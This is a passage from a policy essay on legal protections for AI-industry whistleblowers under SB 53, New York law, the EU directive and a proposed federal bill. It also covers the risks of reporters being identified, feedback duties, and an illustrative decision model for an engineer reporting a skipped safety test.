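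The bill would protect reports of lawbreaking, of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe for a danger to count as "substantial and specific." An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department or sue, and could win her job back with double back pay, according to BillTrack50. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added contractors, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* says the original bill already covered them.

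Grassley and Coons offered that later version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The amendment had not become law by mid-November. MeriTalk reports that a Senate committee approved its defence bill on 12 June. In July, the House passed a different version by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 17 November, senators still hoped to pass the bill before the session ended, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The article mentions a child-safety measure in the Senate's package of amendments but not the whistleblower proposal, so the defence bill might pass without the protections.

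| Law | Who has protection | What she must reasonably believe | Whom she can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, general law | Any employee | The company broke a law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager or a colleague who can investigate |
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees | There is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague who can investigate |
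| New York, Section 740 | Employees and contractors | The company broke a law or created a substantial and specific danger to health or safety | A supervisor, then usually a public body |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors and others | Someone breached EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, an authority or, in limited cases, the public |
| Federal bill, not in force | Employees and contractors | The company broke a law or failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal officials, Congress or the employer |

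None of the American measures in the table expressly protects talking to a journalist, so the sources behind AIWI's 16 disclosures to journalists would have gained little from them. SB 53 and the federal bill restrict contracts that stop people from making protected reports, but neither would by itself stop a company from paying departing staff not to criticise it in public.

### Fear of identification

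SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. Even if a report has no name on it, the company may have other ways to find out who filed it, for example if an engineer used her work laptop.

1. If she signs in with her company account, the server may record who she is even though the report has no name on it.
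2. If she doesn't have to sign in, the company's network may still record that her laptop opened the form at 14:05, and the form may record that a report arrived at 14:12.
3. Security software on the laptop may store the pages she visits and the files she opens.
4. If she attaches a document, an access log may show who downloaded it, and the file may contain her username.
5. The company may be able to compare her wording with her emails.

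As with leak tracing, combining the records shortens the list of suspects. If 40 people opened the form in a week and five knew about the fault, perhaps only two are in both groups. Hosting the form with an outside firm would hide the sign-in but not the connection from her laptop. Using her own phone on a mobile network would hide the connection too, but the document log could still point to her, as could facts that only a few people knew.

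LawAI expects companies to be able to identify many internal reporters, especially if only covered employees can use the form. It notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying. An employee may use the form if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she can sue over retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore follow the procedure, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

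Debevoise advises companies to protect anonymous reporters throughout an investigation and not to share their names if investigators learn them. A company could make this protection more credible by giving an outside gatekeeper control of the relevant logs, much as airlines do with flight data.

New York offers a channel outside the company. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report, describes an alert from the state's attorney general, Letitia James, inviting AI workers and anyone else with relevant inside knowledge to use her office's whistleblower portal. They can report without giving their names. An engineer who uses the portal from her own phone leaves no record on her employer's systems, although she still has to trust the state. By contrast, LawAI says California's official external channels are not required to offer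 reporters anonymity or even confidentiality.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, which should help investigators who need more detail. However, reports must still concern a suspected breach of the AI Act.

Outside intermediaries can help people who aren't ready to approach an authority. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. This addresses a different cause of silence, uncertainty about whether a problem is serious. The nonprofit Psst offers a digital safe where insiders can leave information, and it looks for others with similar concerns.

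Matching could make each person feel less exposed, because two engineers who come forward together are harder to dismiss or single out. But if only one of them uses the safe, the information may go no further. A rule that requires a second complaint before anyone acts has the same weakness. An intermediary also can't order a company to hand over its test records. Nonprofits are not on SB 53's list of recipients, so an engineer should get legal advice before giving confidential documents to one.

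### The belief that nothing will change

Under SB 53, a large developer has to send the anonymous reporter a monthly update on its investigation and its response. The EU directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within about three months. These duties should help people who think nobody reads their reports. They may not help those who think managers read the reports and change nothing, since a company could comply by writing "we investigated and took no action".

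An explanation would be more useful than a bare status report. Debevoise recommends telling employees, where appropriate, about the costs and competing considerations behind a decision. An engineer might learn that her colleagues had replaced the test she thought they had skipped. If the explanation is poor, she at least knows it may be time to go elsewhere.

SB 53 also requires the company to share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. If the same complaint keeps appearing, the board can ask why nobody has fixed the problem. But each additional reader might recognise the author, and the exclusion does not cover an accused manager's friends on the board. Even monthly updates carry some risk, because an engineer who reads them at work creates a log entry each time.

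The law can protect a covered employee who reports a danger to officials, but those officials may be unable to do anything about it. LawAI says California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if no law has been broken, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports but lacks clear powers to make the companies change their behaviour.

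Limited expertise is another constraint, since an official who doesn't understand a test can't judge whether skipping it was reckless. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the attorney general's office had announced plans to hire an AI expert.

Companies could also publish their rules and results. AIWI said in *AI Companies*, its July 2025 campaign announcement, that OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not. Outsiders therefore couldn't compare the five companies' promises about who can read a report or when its author will hear back. SB 53 has since required large developers to run an anonymous reporting process and tell covered employees about their rights, but its whistleblower section doesn't require them to publish the procedure.

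AIWI's minimum standard calls for policies that explain who is protected, which channels exist, how investigations work and how to report outside the company. A policy could meet that standard without saying whether the company may search its logs to identify who sent an anonymous report, which matters a great deal to a nervous engineer. A useful policy would state whether such searches are allowed, name the people who can open a report, and give a deadline for replying.

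AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, along with evidence of improvements. This could change the minds of staff who have only heard about complaints that failed. But when numbers are small, colleagues could work out who made a report. If a company announced that it had upheld one complaint about biological testing in the spring, everyone on that team might guess whose it was. Annual totals and a few disguised accounts of reports that worked would be safer.

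Outside evaluators can make action on a concern more likely if they have access to both staff and test records. If an evaluator interviews everyone who worked on a model's release, an engineer can mention the skipped test without requesting a meeting that would draw attention to her, and the evaluator can check the records. But the company may control the evaluator's access and what the evaluator can publish. Staff also need written guidance on what they may tell an evaluator, particularly after Balesni's claim that OpenAI distrusted him for talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not protect the evaluators from retaliation.

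### A skipped test, through two channels

Suppose an engineer on the safety team of a large AI developer in San Francisco thinks her manager skipped a test of whether a new model would help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. The company's published framework promises "appropriate testing" but doesn't name this test. Only she, her manager and three other engineers know what happened. She is deciding between the company's anonymous form and New York's portal.

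| Who learns what | Company's form | New York's portal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who run the channel | The allegation, and perhaps sign-in or network records | The allegation, without her name |
| Her manager | That someone complained, once investigators ask about the test | Nothing, unless the state contacts the company |
| Officers and directors | The report and the response, within a quarter | Nothing, unless the state contacts the company |
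| The engineer | A monthly update | Possibly nothing |

The law may not protect her, whichever channel she chooses. The danger doesn't meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because humans would direct the attack. She would be protected if she reasonably believed that the company had broken its framework, but the framework's phrase "appropriate testing" is so vague that a court might disagree. Her position would be much stronger if the framework named the test, or if the company falsely announced that it had run the test.

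Even a covered employee who reported a real catastrophic risk through the New York portal might lose SB 53's protection if the danger broke no law, because "the Attorney General" in SB 53 presumably means California's. California's general law protects reports to any government agency, but only reports of suspected violations.

If she worked in New York, Section 740 would probably suit her better, because a threat to hospital patients could well be a substantial and specific danger. She might not have to notify her employer first, because her manager already knows. If she worked in Paris, the missing test might itself breach the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and document adversarial testing.

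We can use the decision rule to compare the channels, with V = 100, L = 100 and k = 5 as in the opening example. Suppose a report through the company's form has a 20% chance of changing something. Her manager hears about the report, picks one of the four engineers at random to blame, and has a 40% chance of punishing whomever he picks. Her risk of punishment is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. If logs narrow the suspects to two, it rises to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

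New York's office has less chance of changing anything, say 10%, because it isn't clear that anyone broke a law. But the chance that it contacts the company is only 30%, so her risk is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 with four suspects and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 with two.

| Channel | Suspects | a·V | r·L + k | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's form | 4 | 20 | 15 | Reports |
| Company's form | 2 | 20 | 25 | Silent |
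| New York's portal | 4 | 10 | 8 | Reports |
| New York's portal | 2 | 10 | 11 | Silent |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the portal can be much safer without being much more attractive, and how logs inside the company can deter a report to someone outside it.

Legal protection could reverse the result in the second row. Suppose a successful lawsuit would win her compensation worth 75, and she has a 50% chance of winning if the law covers her. If the framework names the test, she is confident that the law covers her. Her expected loss from punishment falls to 100 − 0.5 × 75 = 62.5, the right side becomes 17.5, and she reports. With the vague framework, she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the law covers her. Her overall chance of winning falls to 25%, the right side is about 21, and she stays silent. A more precise safety framework would therefore encourage her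 to report even if the whistleblower law stayed the same.

### False reports, secrets and spies

Easier reporting could also lead to more false or malicious reports. The laws don't protect someone who knowingly lies, because she has no reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but losing that protection matters little if she is anonymous. Debevoise notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in large cases, has complained about frivolous claims for awards. SB 53 offers no reward, which removes one motive for lying.

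The risk also depends on what the report alleges. Investigators may be able to tell from test records within an hour whether a test ran, regardless of who sent the report or why. An anonymous claim that a manager bullied people into silence is much harder to investigate. Debevoise advises companies to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, since they may contain a legitimate concern. A two-way mailbox lets investigators ask for details, and a confidential system like NASA's lets them speak to the reporter before discarding her name.

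Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee give valuable secrets to a competitor. The federal bill reduces this risk by protecting reports of danger only when they go to appropriate officials or to people inside the company, and by excluding highly speculative fears. But this leaves an engineer unprotected if she tells the public after her managers and regulators have both ignored her. She could often describe a safety failure without revealing much of value, for example by saying that a test didn't run without disclosing any code.

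The risk of espionage is a more serious objection, because a spy who copies files could claim to be gathering evidence for a regulator. But the right to report a danger does not include a right to copy everything related to it. If security staff see suspicious copying, a gatekeeper outside the management chain could decide whether to let them find out who did it.

Whistleblowing can also improve security. The federal bill would protect reports of weaknesses that could let someone steal a model. That protection might have covered some of the security complaints OpenAI employees made for years.

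### Evidence that the measures work

No published evidence shows that SB 53, New York's portal, the EU's tool or any company's whistleblowing policy has increased the reporting of AI harms. The evidence from other fields is suggestive at best. Ganz and Koch cite research showing that companies improve their internal policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously, but a better policy doesn't necessarily produce more reports. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of roughly $5 million each. This shows that a well-funded programme can attract useful information, but not how many of those people would have come forward without the money, or what would happen in a field where the dangerous conduct is often legal.

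The effect of SB 53 can be tested fairly well, because its protection for reports of catastrophic risk covers only some employees at a company, and the others could serve as a comparison group. Suppose that reports of danger from covered employees rose from four to seven per hundred people after the law took effect in January 2026, while reports from their colleagues rose from three to four. The extra rise of two per hundred would be only a rough estimate of the law's effect, because covered employees see different problems from their colleagues and nobody is sure exactly who is covered.

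Large developers should already have many of the figures, since they have to show internal reports to their directors every quarter. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary, like lists of known whistleblowers, will leave out everyone who stayed silent.
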